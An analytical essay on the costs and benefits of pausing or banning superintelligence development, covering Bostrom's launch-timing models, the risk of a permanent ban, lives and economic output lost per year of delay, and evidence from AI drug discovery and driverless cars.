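The model assumes that a successful launch ends background risk. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect a large reduction, since a superintelligence that served people well could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. But Heninger says it isn't clear whether more powerful AI would make biosecurity better or worse, and that anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology has no reason to build it as a defence against synthetic biology.

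To allow for this doubt, let *s* be the yearly risk that remains after a successful launch. If every year of civilisation's existence counts equally, the threshold becomes (*r* − *s*) ÷ (*r* + *k*), the same form as Bostrom's formula for individual lifespans. If AI removes only half of a 0.1 percent background risk, the transition risk has to fall to 1 percent instead of 2, and the best wait is 60 years instead of 46. If AI leaves background risk unchanged or raises it, someone who cares only about how long civilisation lasts should never launch it.

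But most people also care about how good the years are. If life after a launch is *q* times as good, the threshold is (*r* − *s*/*q*) ÷ (*r* + *k*). If AI made every later year ten times as good but didn't reduce background risk at all, the best wait would be 49 years, only slightly longer than if AI removed the risk completely. Even if AI doubled the background risk, the best wait would be just 51 years. The argument against a permanent ban therefore requires AI to bring a large benefit, but this can be a much better life even if the world is no safer. Someone who expects neither benefit from AI loses little by giving it up.

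The philosopher David Thorstad points out a tension in arguments that assume both a dangerous world and a vast future. *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that if a high risk continues century after century, it shrinks the value of later centuries. Suppose every century is equally good and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. People can then expect only four more complete centuries, and halving the present century's risk adds half a century. If the risk were 50 percent a century, they could expect just one more, and the same halving would still add only half a century. A more dangerous world therefore doesn't make a one-off reduction in risk more valuable.

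The cost of a ban also depends on how much AI would reduce the risk. If AI cut it from 20 percent a century to 15, people could expect 5.7 centuries instead of four, and never launching would be better whenever the transition risk exceeded about 29 percent. If AI cut it to 1 percent, they could expect 99 centuries, and the break-even risk would be 96 percent. Anyone who claims that a ban forfeits almost everything must assume either that AI would cut the risk to around 1 percent or that the future would improve very quickly. Alexander's estimate supports neither assumption, because it covers only the danger without AI.

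Thorstad accepts that preventing extinction would be overwhelmingly valuable if humanity were in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a very safe one, but he doubts that anyone has shown that it is. AI is one of the few developments that might plausibly bring about the safe period. Spreading to other planets might also bring it about, and Heninger thinks people could do that without advanced AI.

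### Whether the background risk would stay the same

Background risk is unlikely to stay constant for centuries, though assuming that it does simplifies the calculation. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, predicts that technological breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. If background risk starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every twenty years, the best wait falls from 46 years to 28.

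In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that if technology stalls, humanity might get stuck at a stage where it can make terrible weapons but can't yet defend itself against them. He compares this to climbing a cliff without a rope, where anyone who stops to rest will eventually tire and fall. On this view, the danger comes from staying at that stage, so slowing down prolongs it.

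MacAskill's argument is about stagnation in general, and a ban on AI would cause stagnation only if other research depended on AI. If people kept improving vaccines, air filters and methods of detecting new viruses, background risk could fall without AI. If that risk started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every twenty years, the total risk would stay below about 3 percent however long people waited, and the best wait would be 150 years.

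If the risk halved every ten years, it would fall faster than the transition risk, and the model would give no launch date. Each extra year of waiting would increase the overall chance of eventual success, so a society that waited as long as its chances kept improving would never launch and never succeed. This rule fails because it considers only the chance of a good outcome, not when that outcome arrives. Any preference for sooner over later, or any concern for people who die during the wait, would give the model a launch date again.

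### Safety research under a ban

Waiting lowers transition risk only if researchers keep making progress. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists the main benefits of an open-ended pause as more time for safety research, philosophy and careful policy, and for training new people to do this work. Whether researchers would use that time well is uncertain. Under the draft treaty, members would have to contribute to the agency's regular budget, but their contributions to safety research would be voluntary. Fewer companies would have a commercial reason to fund safety research, and talented students might avoid a field whose main product was illegal.

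A ban would also prevent researchers from ever having a finished system to test before release, which is when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest. They could still study existing models and do theoretical work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that current methods cannot make superintelligence safe, would presumably see less value in experiments on more powerful versions of the same systems. Their plan to breed cleverer researchers is meant to speed up progress in another way.

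The best length of wait depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. With a 20 percent initial risk and a background risk of 0.1 percent, a fall in yearly safety progress from 5 percent to 1 percent lengthens the best wait from 46 years to 79. Despite the longer wait, the chance of success drops from 94 percent to 84. If progress is below 0.4 percent a year, even the first year of waiting does more harm than good. At Alexander's background risk, that threshold is 2.8 percent.

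If all safety research stopped permanently, launching immediately would be the best choice in the model even at a 99 percent transition risk, since any chance of survival is better than certain extinction later. That conclusion holds only if civilisation's ultimate fate is all that matters. Few people would trade several hundred fairly safe years for a 1 percent chance at a longer future, and the people alive at the time would have good reason to refuse.

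### How a delay could become permanent

In a 2023 interview excerpted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said he had begun to worry about a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. He thought this unlikely, though more likely than a year earlier, and still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. He feared that herd behaviour would push public concern too far. Stigma might make it impossible to speak well of AI, and censorship and surveillance might then make that attitude permanent. Bensinger replied that society was far more likely to do too little than too much. Mowshowitz, who doubts that cultural attitudes stay fixed for so long, put the chance of a permanent stop between 1 and 10 percent, assuming that AGI isn't very hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades.

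In his 2026 paper, Bostrom links the risk that a pause becomes permanent to how the pause begins. He thinks officials who impose a moratorium for technical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who impose one in response to a mass movement against AI. He worries most about a tightly enforced global ban, because no country could then continue development and end the pattern of postponing launch.

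The rules for ending a halt, like fear, could make it permanent. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the agency's fifteen-member council could change the technical limits, including the amount of computing power that countries may use without supervision. But changing the treaty's basic purpose would require every member's consent. If a hundred countries belonged and each were independently 99 percent likely to agree, the chance of unanimity would be 37 percent. A conference would review the treaty every three years, but it couldn't end the ban by itself. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

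Yudkowsky and Soares want the treaty to be hard to change so that members can't weaken it under short-term pressure. They also point out that treaties of unlimited duration can still end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, and the United States withdrew in 2019. A ban on AI might well end the same way. Development would then resume because cooperation had broken down, regardless of how safe the technology had become.

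Too strict a safety standard could also turn a halt into a ban. Scher and his co-authors want to wait until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, but research will never bring the risk to exactly zero. Suppose regulators settle for a transition risk of 1 in 10,000. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, they would wait 152 years. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation would have a 14 percent chance of suffering another catastrophe first. Its overall chance of success would be 86 percent, compared with 94 percent if AI were launched after 46 years. Regulators might accept that loss without noticing it, since people would blame them for a failed launch but not for a plague that AI might have prevented.

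If each year of a halt has a small chance *h* of making it permanent, and a permanent ban is as bad as a background catastrophe, the model can add *h* to the background risk *r*. With *r* at 0.1 percent, an *h* of 0.1 percent a year shortens the best wait from 46 years to 33, and an *h* of 1 percent shortens it to two. The effect is smaller for someone like Mowshowitz, who thinks a permanent ban is much less bad than extinction.

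An agreement that lapsed on a fixed date unless its members renewed it would be less likely to become permanent, but might end too early. Suppose a halt lapses after ten years and developers launch at once, when the transition risk has fallen only from 20 to 12 percent. At a background risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of success is 87 percent, compared with 94 percent at the best launch date. A halt that never ends loses all 94 percentage points instead of seven, about fourteen times as much. A fixed date is therefore better unless ending too early is more than fourteen times as likely as never ending. If the initial risk is 99 percent, however, it is still 60 percent after ten years, and launching then loses more than half as much as never launching. People who think a launch now would almost certainly kill everyone therefore have good reason to prefer a treaty that is very hard to end, even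 though they don't want it to last forever.

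## One year of delay, counted in lives and output

A year is tiny compared with a future of a billion years, but about 62 million people die in one, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He thinks AI can fix "scores of common causes of death" and names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wartime, but he gives no total for the deaths it could prevent.

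### Deaths per year of delay

A year's delay would cost 62 million lives only if advanced AI could prevent every death. Otherwise the loss depends on the share of deaths it would prevent once its benefits had fully arrived:

*lives lost = share of deaths that mature AI would prevent × 62 million × years of delay*

The formula works even if the benefits arrive slowly. Suppose AI prevents 1 percent of deaths in its first year, 2 percent in its second, and so on up to 20 percent, where it stays. If it starts a year late, the share of deaths it prevents is one percentage point lower in each of the first twenty years. That is 620,000 lives a year, or 12.4 million in all, which is 20 percent of one year's 62 million deaths. Slow clinical trials therefore push the loss from a delay into later decades without eliminating it.

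| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in the chance of everyone dying that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 20% | 12 million | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.4 points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.8 points |

The last column is based on a world population of 8.2 billion and counts every death equally. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, but an AI catastrophe would kill children too. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore makes waiting look better, unless the new medicine would also give old people very long lives. Preventing a death also usually only postpones it, as when a woman cured of cancer at seventy has a fatal stroke at eighty.

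### How many deaths AI could prevent

Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, which would prevent close to 100 percent of deaths. Andreessen's examples are road crashes and friendly fire, which account for a much smaller share. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or 2 percent of all deaths, and friendly fire kills very few.

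Amodei's forecast lies between these. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. For comparison, the age-adjusted American death rate fell by 43 percent between 1969 and 2013. If AI brought the whole world another such improvement, a year's delay would mean about 27 million more deaths. This estimate is generous, because part of the American decline came from people giving up smoking, and because new treatments reach poor countries late. For example, drugs that cure hepatitis C came onto the market in 2013, but by 2022 only about a fifth of the people infected had received them, according to the World Health Organization.

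Amodei accepts that experiments on living things take time, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so a drug with a dramatic effect could get through trials much faster. This argument is fair for cures for acute illness but weaker for a treatment for ageing, because both the benefits and the side effects may take years to appear.

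Trials can also limit the number of new drugs. If hospitals can test only a hundred a year, and chemists already supply a hundred reasonable candidates, an AI that designs a thousand more saves nobody, so delaying it does no harm. To save lives, the AI has to supply better candidates or make testing cheaper.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which first tests for a benefit to patients, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. They estimated that if this pattern continued, a new drug's chance of getting through every phase would roughly double, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. That would be a large gain for one industry, but far less than half a century of progress in a decade.

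Rentosertib is probably the best-documented case. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In a randomised trial that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo. The margins of error overlap, and twelve weeks is too short to tell whether the drug helps patients live longer.

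Insilico says it settled on the molecule within about eighteen months, a stage that often takes several years. It then took another four years to reach this one small result. If discovery normally takes four years and testing eight, cutting discovery to eighteen months shortens the whole process only from twelve years to nine and a half. Early results can also fail to hold up. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped its AI-discovered treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer-term data did not confirm the first signs of benefit.

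Chemists designed these drugs with the tools of several years ago. Amodei is writing about far more capable systems, but their drugs would still have to pass phase 2, where many fail because researchers have misunderstood the disease. AI might prevent 5 percent of deaths just by continuing to improve the industry's success rate for a few decades, but preventing 50 percent would require a much better understanding of disease than biologists now have.

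### Output per year of delay

Suppose advanced AI permanently raises economic growth. If it arrives a year late, the economy spends one more year growing at the old rate, and every later year starts from a lower base:

*later output with the delay = output without it × (1 + old growth rate) ÷ (1 + new growth rate)*

| Growth rises from 3% a year to | Output lost in every later year | How far the economy runs behind |
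|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 3 months |
| 10% | 6% | 8 months |
| 30% | 21% | 11 months |

One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year. A loss of 21 percent would be far worse than any recent recession. But the people who suffered it would still be getting richer faster than anyone in history, and they would reach any given income eleven months late.

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen makes the best-known case for taking compound growth seriously. He writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. His arithmetic is right, since growing that much more slowly for 120 years cuts income by about 70 percent. But his example depends on growth staying lower for more than a century. If annual growth rose from 3 to 4 percent one year late,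 income would be about 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the delay would have to last 120 years to match the loss in his example. His argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause.

Economists disagree by a factor of several hundred about how much AI will raise growth. Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is among the lowest. He multiplies the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. This gives a rise in productivity of at most 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. On this estimate, a year's delay would cost the United States roughly $20 billion a year while the lag lasted. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025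 that AI would raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

In both estimates, AI mostly raises output once rather than permanently speeding up its growth. If a one-time gain starts late, the economy eventually catches up completely. For example, if AI adds 1.5 percent to output over ten years and nothing more after that, a year's delay costs about 0.15 percent of output in each of those ten years and nothing afterwards.

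Acemoglu's result depends heavily on the 4.6 percent figure for the share of work AI could take over. If AI could take over half of all work at the same saving, his method would give a gain of 7 percent. The method also leaves out AI that speeds up science, which forecasts of explosive growth rely on. Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), considers growth of 30 percent a year plausible this century. If machines can do the work of people, including research, more output pays for more machines, which do more work and find better methods, which raises output again. Growth like this has not happened before because human populations cannot grow that fast.

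The main reply to predictions of explosive growth is that some tasks will hold back the rest. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, but people still do the remaining 10 percent at the old pace, output can rise at most tenfold. That increase would be enormous, but it would end. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments and finds explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but concludes that confidence about it is not yet justified.

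Larger benefits also come with larger dangers. An AI that makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year has to replace most human workers, including AI researchers, and these are the systems people want to delay. The AI in Acemoglu's calculation is a modest office tool that is unlikely to kill everyone. An estimate that combines Davidson's benefits with Acemoglu's risks is inconsistent, because the two describe different technologies.

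### What waiting for safer cars would cost

Car crashes come first on Andreessen's list. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they modelled. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths under both policies to more than half a million additional American deaths from waiting.

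RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they ran.

| | Early release | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars start out 10 percent safer than human drivers and become 90 percent safer by 2035. Waiting twenty years results in 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. The formula used above for disease gives nearly the same answer. If cars that are 90 percent safer cover 80 percent of all miles, they prevent about 72 percent of road deaths, or about 27,000 of the 37,000 American road deaths in 2016. The close match is partly luck, because traffic grows in these scenarios and the later cars spread faster.

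Waiting leads to more deaths for two reasons. Cars that are already 10 percent safer save lives as soon as they are introduced. The cars also learn from driving, so they improve faster when many people use them. Waiting would cause few extra deaths only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

The model leaves out public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and she thought the best policy probably lay between the two. By her figures, if a backlash kept the cars off the road until after 2070, early release would still save more lives on average as long as the chance of such a backlash was below 47 percent. She admitted, in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that nobody knew how to demonstrate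 that a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company that developed driverless vehicles, and says this had no influence on the work.

Something like the backlash did happen, but only to individual companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carried on, and its cars now provide most of the evidence.

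*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for an institute that American insurers fund, is the most careful independent comparison of driverless cars and human drivers so far. Driverless-car companies have to report minor scrapes that human drivers don't usually report, so a simple count makes the cars look worse than they are. The researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers had in the same areas. Their injury-crash rate was 81 percent lower.

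Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3 percent more in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from only two crashes. The comparison excludes motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet drive. About half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without making the driving better. The human average also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful driver.

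Waymo's figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 of these more serious crashes instead of an expected 58. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that totals like these can serve as publicity and hide unusual failures. But the independent study and reports of individual crashes both support the overall result for injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) looked at 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo was at fault, it was usually too cautious, like one that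 stopped in a motorway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge because it was not allowed to go further.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over 50 million miles proves little. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) mentions three fatal crashes involving Waymos, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault.

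The newspaper also found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. But crashes per mile fell by more than half, because Waymo's driverless mileage in the city grew faster, from about 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million in the following eighteen months. Part of that fall probably comes from a change in the federal rules, which in June 2025 stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts.

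These results suggest that the loss from waiting for very safe cars is smaller than Kalra and Groves estimated. On crashes with injuries, Waymo has reached the range they called nearly perfect, and it did so with a small fleet. They had ruled out such rapid improvement without widespread use. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 14,000. Nobody knows yet whether the cars would do as well on every American road in every kind of weather.

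The harm from delaying driverless cars depends on how quickly they would otherwise spread. Waymo estimates that its current fleet prevents one crash with serious injuries about every eight days. Taking those cars off the road for a year would therefore cause about 45 such crashes during that year. If the pause also delayed the time when driverless cars cover most American miles, it would cause more than 20,000 deaths, nearly all of them decades from now.

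Alexander's distinction between reactors and AI also applies to cars. A society can recover from a faulty car, so the case for releasing imperfect cars doesn't extend to superintelligence.

### Keeping the specialised systems

A pause on superintelligence need not affect driverless cars or drug-design software. Fortune's 2023 reply to Andreessen asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. If no one is, much of the loss in the tables above would not occur.

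The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes stopping only systems that combine high capability, broad generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. A program that plays Go better than any human is highly capable but narrow. A question-answering system may be capable and general but take no action by itself. Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" under such a rule. He argues that medicine already has millions of clever researchers, who need powerful tools more than they need artificial colleagues. He concedes that cures would arrive later and calls this a real cost.

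The size of that loss depends on what limits medical research. If researchers mostly lack good tools, Aguirre is right. The drug trials suggest he is partly right, since specialised software already produces safer molecules. But the drugs still fail in phase 2 at the normal rate, and understanding a disease well enough to avoid this may take general reasoning across many fields, then a great many experiments. Amodei's half-century of progress depends on AI that does the biologist's whole job. If such AI would prevent 50 percent of deaths, and tools alone could achieve nine tenths of that, a year of restriction would lead to 3 million additional deaths instead of 31 million. If tools could achieve only half, it would lead to more than 15 million.

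Tools would preserve much less of the economic gain, at least on forecasts of explosive growth. A tool needs somebody to use it, so the number of people limits what tools can add. Suppose tools double what every worker produces over twenty years, which is far more than Acemoglu expects. Growth would rise from 3 percent a year to between 6 and 7 percent. If unrestricted AI would have brought 30 percent growth, a year with only tools would still leave later output about 18 percent lower, compared with 21 percent for a year with no new AI. People who expect explosive growth therefore have good reason to reject Aguirre's claim that little would be lost, but on cautious forecasts he is probably right.

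The boundary would also be hard to enforce. Many specialised products now run on top of general models, and adding ordinary software is often enough to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. Aguirre would enforce the limit partly by capping the computing power used for a system. A low cap could hold back useful tools, while a high one would let through systems close to those he wants to stop. Tool AI also has its own dangers, such as helping someone make chemical weapons. Aguirre is unsure whether people can manage these dangers.

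He also argues that even if only the most general systems can bring the greatest benefits, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards" if people wait until those systems are safe, whereas rushing could kill us all. "Almost everyone" is fair if the wait lasts ten years, but not if it lasts fifty, because billions of people now alive would die before it ended.

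## Superintelligence sooner or later for people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers how long people now alive should wait for superintelligence if they want the longest and best lives they can expect. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

### A risky operation

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. A patient with advanced heart disease could die on any day, and the danger grows each month. An operation might kill him at once, but if it works he gets many more years in better health. Whether he should have it now depends on how much he fears the risk, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

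In the simplest version of the problem, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that without it they have 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he supposes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

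*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

Launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. If a successful launch would raise it only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

The 97 percent limit applies only if delay is impossible. Otherwise, people would first need to consider whether waiting would make superintelligence safer, just as a patient facing an operation that kills 97 percent of patients would first ask whether it will be safer next year.

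### How long to wait

Let *m0* be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m1* the rate after it. In Bostrom's model these are 2.5 percent (one in 40) and 0.07 percent (one in 1,400). As before, *P* is the current transition risk and *k* the yearly rate of safety progress.

Someone who waits another year gets to live that year. The launch also becomes safer by *kP*, and a successful launch is worth 1/*m1* years to her, so she gains *kP*/*m1* expected years. But she has a chance *m0* of dying during the wait, and would then lose the (1 − *P*)/*m1* years she could expect from a launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

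*1 + kP/m1 > m0(1 − P)/m1*

The two sides are equal, and the time to launch has come, when

*P = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)*

The condition for civilisation's survival has the same form, with background catastrophes in place of individual deaths.

Suppose the transition risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. People should launch when it reaches 0.0243 ÷ 0.125, or 19 percent, which takes about 9.5 years. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because he treats 10 percent as the total fall over a year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5 percent. Launching immediately would give people 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.5 years would give them about 900, even though about a fifth of them would die during the wait, and waiting 30 years would give them only about 670.

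| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 17 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
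| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

These are Bostrom's results, except for the 31 years, which he printed as 14.3. A reader found the mistake by rerunning the model. The best wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon finished, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long waits make sense only when the launch is very dangerous and research reduces the danger slowly but steadily.

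Critics are most alarmed by the first-row result that, with no safety progress, people should launch immediately at a 95 percent risk of extinction. The choice in that case is again between launching now and never launching. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the same people should wait until the risk falls to 19 percent. The case for launching at very high risk therefore depends on the belief that safety research makes very little progress.

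The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual number is about 62 million, or less than 0.8 percent of the population. People have 40 years left on average because most are young and will die decades from now, whereas the model applies the same death rate every year. About 7 percent of people now alive would die during a 9.5-year wait, rather than a fifth.

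If the death rate stayed at its present level, people in the example should wait until the transition risk fell to about 6 percent, which would take 20 years. But the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, so the best wait is between 9 and 20 years.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of risk

So far every year of life counts equally, however distant or pleasant it is. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in stages.

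He first adds a discount rate of 3 percent. The years after a successful launch are then worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while life without a launch is worth about 18. Most of the extra 1,400 years are so distant that they hardly count. This lowers the limit for launching now or never from 97 to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure, the most quoted in the paper, therefore depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. Discounting has a smaller effect when people can choose the launch date. In the example, it raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

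If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Impatience then shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because people want the better years to begin sooner. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, whereas without the improvement in quality, the same change would lengthen the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. But no improvement justifies launching immediately at a 50 percent risk if the risk is falling by 10 percent a year. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should wait about 3.6 years to maximize their chance of reaching it.

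Bostrom takes his measure of risk aversion from studies of how people value longer lives. At his middle value, doubling a person's remaining life makes that life only about 1.67 times as valuable to her, so she would accept his double-or-die coin flip only if the chance of doubling were at least 60 percent. Adding risk aversion lengthens the wait again, to 8.4 years.

| Starting risk 50%, safety progress 10% a year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
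|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discount rate of 3%, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Discount rate of 3%, life twice as good, risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |
| Discount rate of 3%, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |

Risk aversion modestly lowers the risk worth accepting, because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. With Bostrom's middle value for risk aversion and no discounting, the highest acceptable risk of death from launching superintelligence now, rather than never, falls only from 97 to 93 percent. However, this assumes that the value of life keeps rising in the same way for centuries, which is untested because no one has lived that long. Someone who thinks 1,400 years of life would be only twice as good as 40 should refuse any risk above 50 percent.

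### Old and young, sick and healthy, poor and rich

The best date differs from person to person. The table applies Bostrom's formula, without discounting, to people with different amounts of life left. The transition risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Years of life left on average | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | None |
| 10 | 50% | About a month |
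| 20 | 33% | 4 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 14% | 13 years |

An 85-year-old man would gain from an immediate launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone, but his granddaughter would lose. She would be better off with a longer wait than the one in the last row, because young people rarely die. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If she cares only about how long she lives, she loses almost nothing by waiting until she reaches middle age.

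Like old people, those who are in poor health or have little to enjoy now have reason to want superintelligence sooner. If its launch would make a poor woman's life ten times as good, she should want it after about four years, while someone whose life would become only twice as good should wait nearly seven. Bostrom notes that although people in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, they die earlier and so have fewer years left on average.

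Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore justify an earlier launch. Whether the old count as badly off is harder to settle. Bostrom rejects the view that they are fortunate because they have already had long lives. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they get a drug that would let them live to fifty. There is only one dose, and he sees no reason to favour the ten-year-old just for having lived less time so far.

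Another view is that seventy years or so make a full life, and more years add little. On this view, the best launch date would be much later, since the young would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and the old would have little to gain from success. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now usually involves illness and loneliness, which advanced AI might remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that even sick old people value their time highly.

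In his argument about priority, he ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. If we instead rank them by what actually happens to them, a child killed at ten by a failed launch is worse off than almost anyone who dies of old age. Giving priority to the worst off could then justify waiting longer.

### Rushing to capability, then pausing

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom also models the decision in two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards a system they could deploy. In the second, they have one and can choose how long to wait before deploying it.

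He expects safety research to go fastest just after the second phase begins. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their results will still apply. Once the system is finished, they can examine its behaviour, raise its abilities gradually and use it to help with the research. They would soon solve the easier problems, and progress would slow again. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the following year, 5 percent a year for five more years and 2 percent a year after that.

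On this schedule, the first 16 months reduce the risk by almost half, which would take about 13 years at 5 percent a year. For each stage, the table gives the risk above which people should keep waiting. It assumes a 3 percent discount rate, that life is twice as good after launch, and that people are not risk-averse.

| Time since the system was ready | Yearly safety progress | Keep waiting if risk is above |
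|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 3% |
| The following year | 25% | 12% |
| The next five years | 5% | 37% |
| After that | 2% | 53% |

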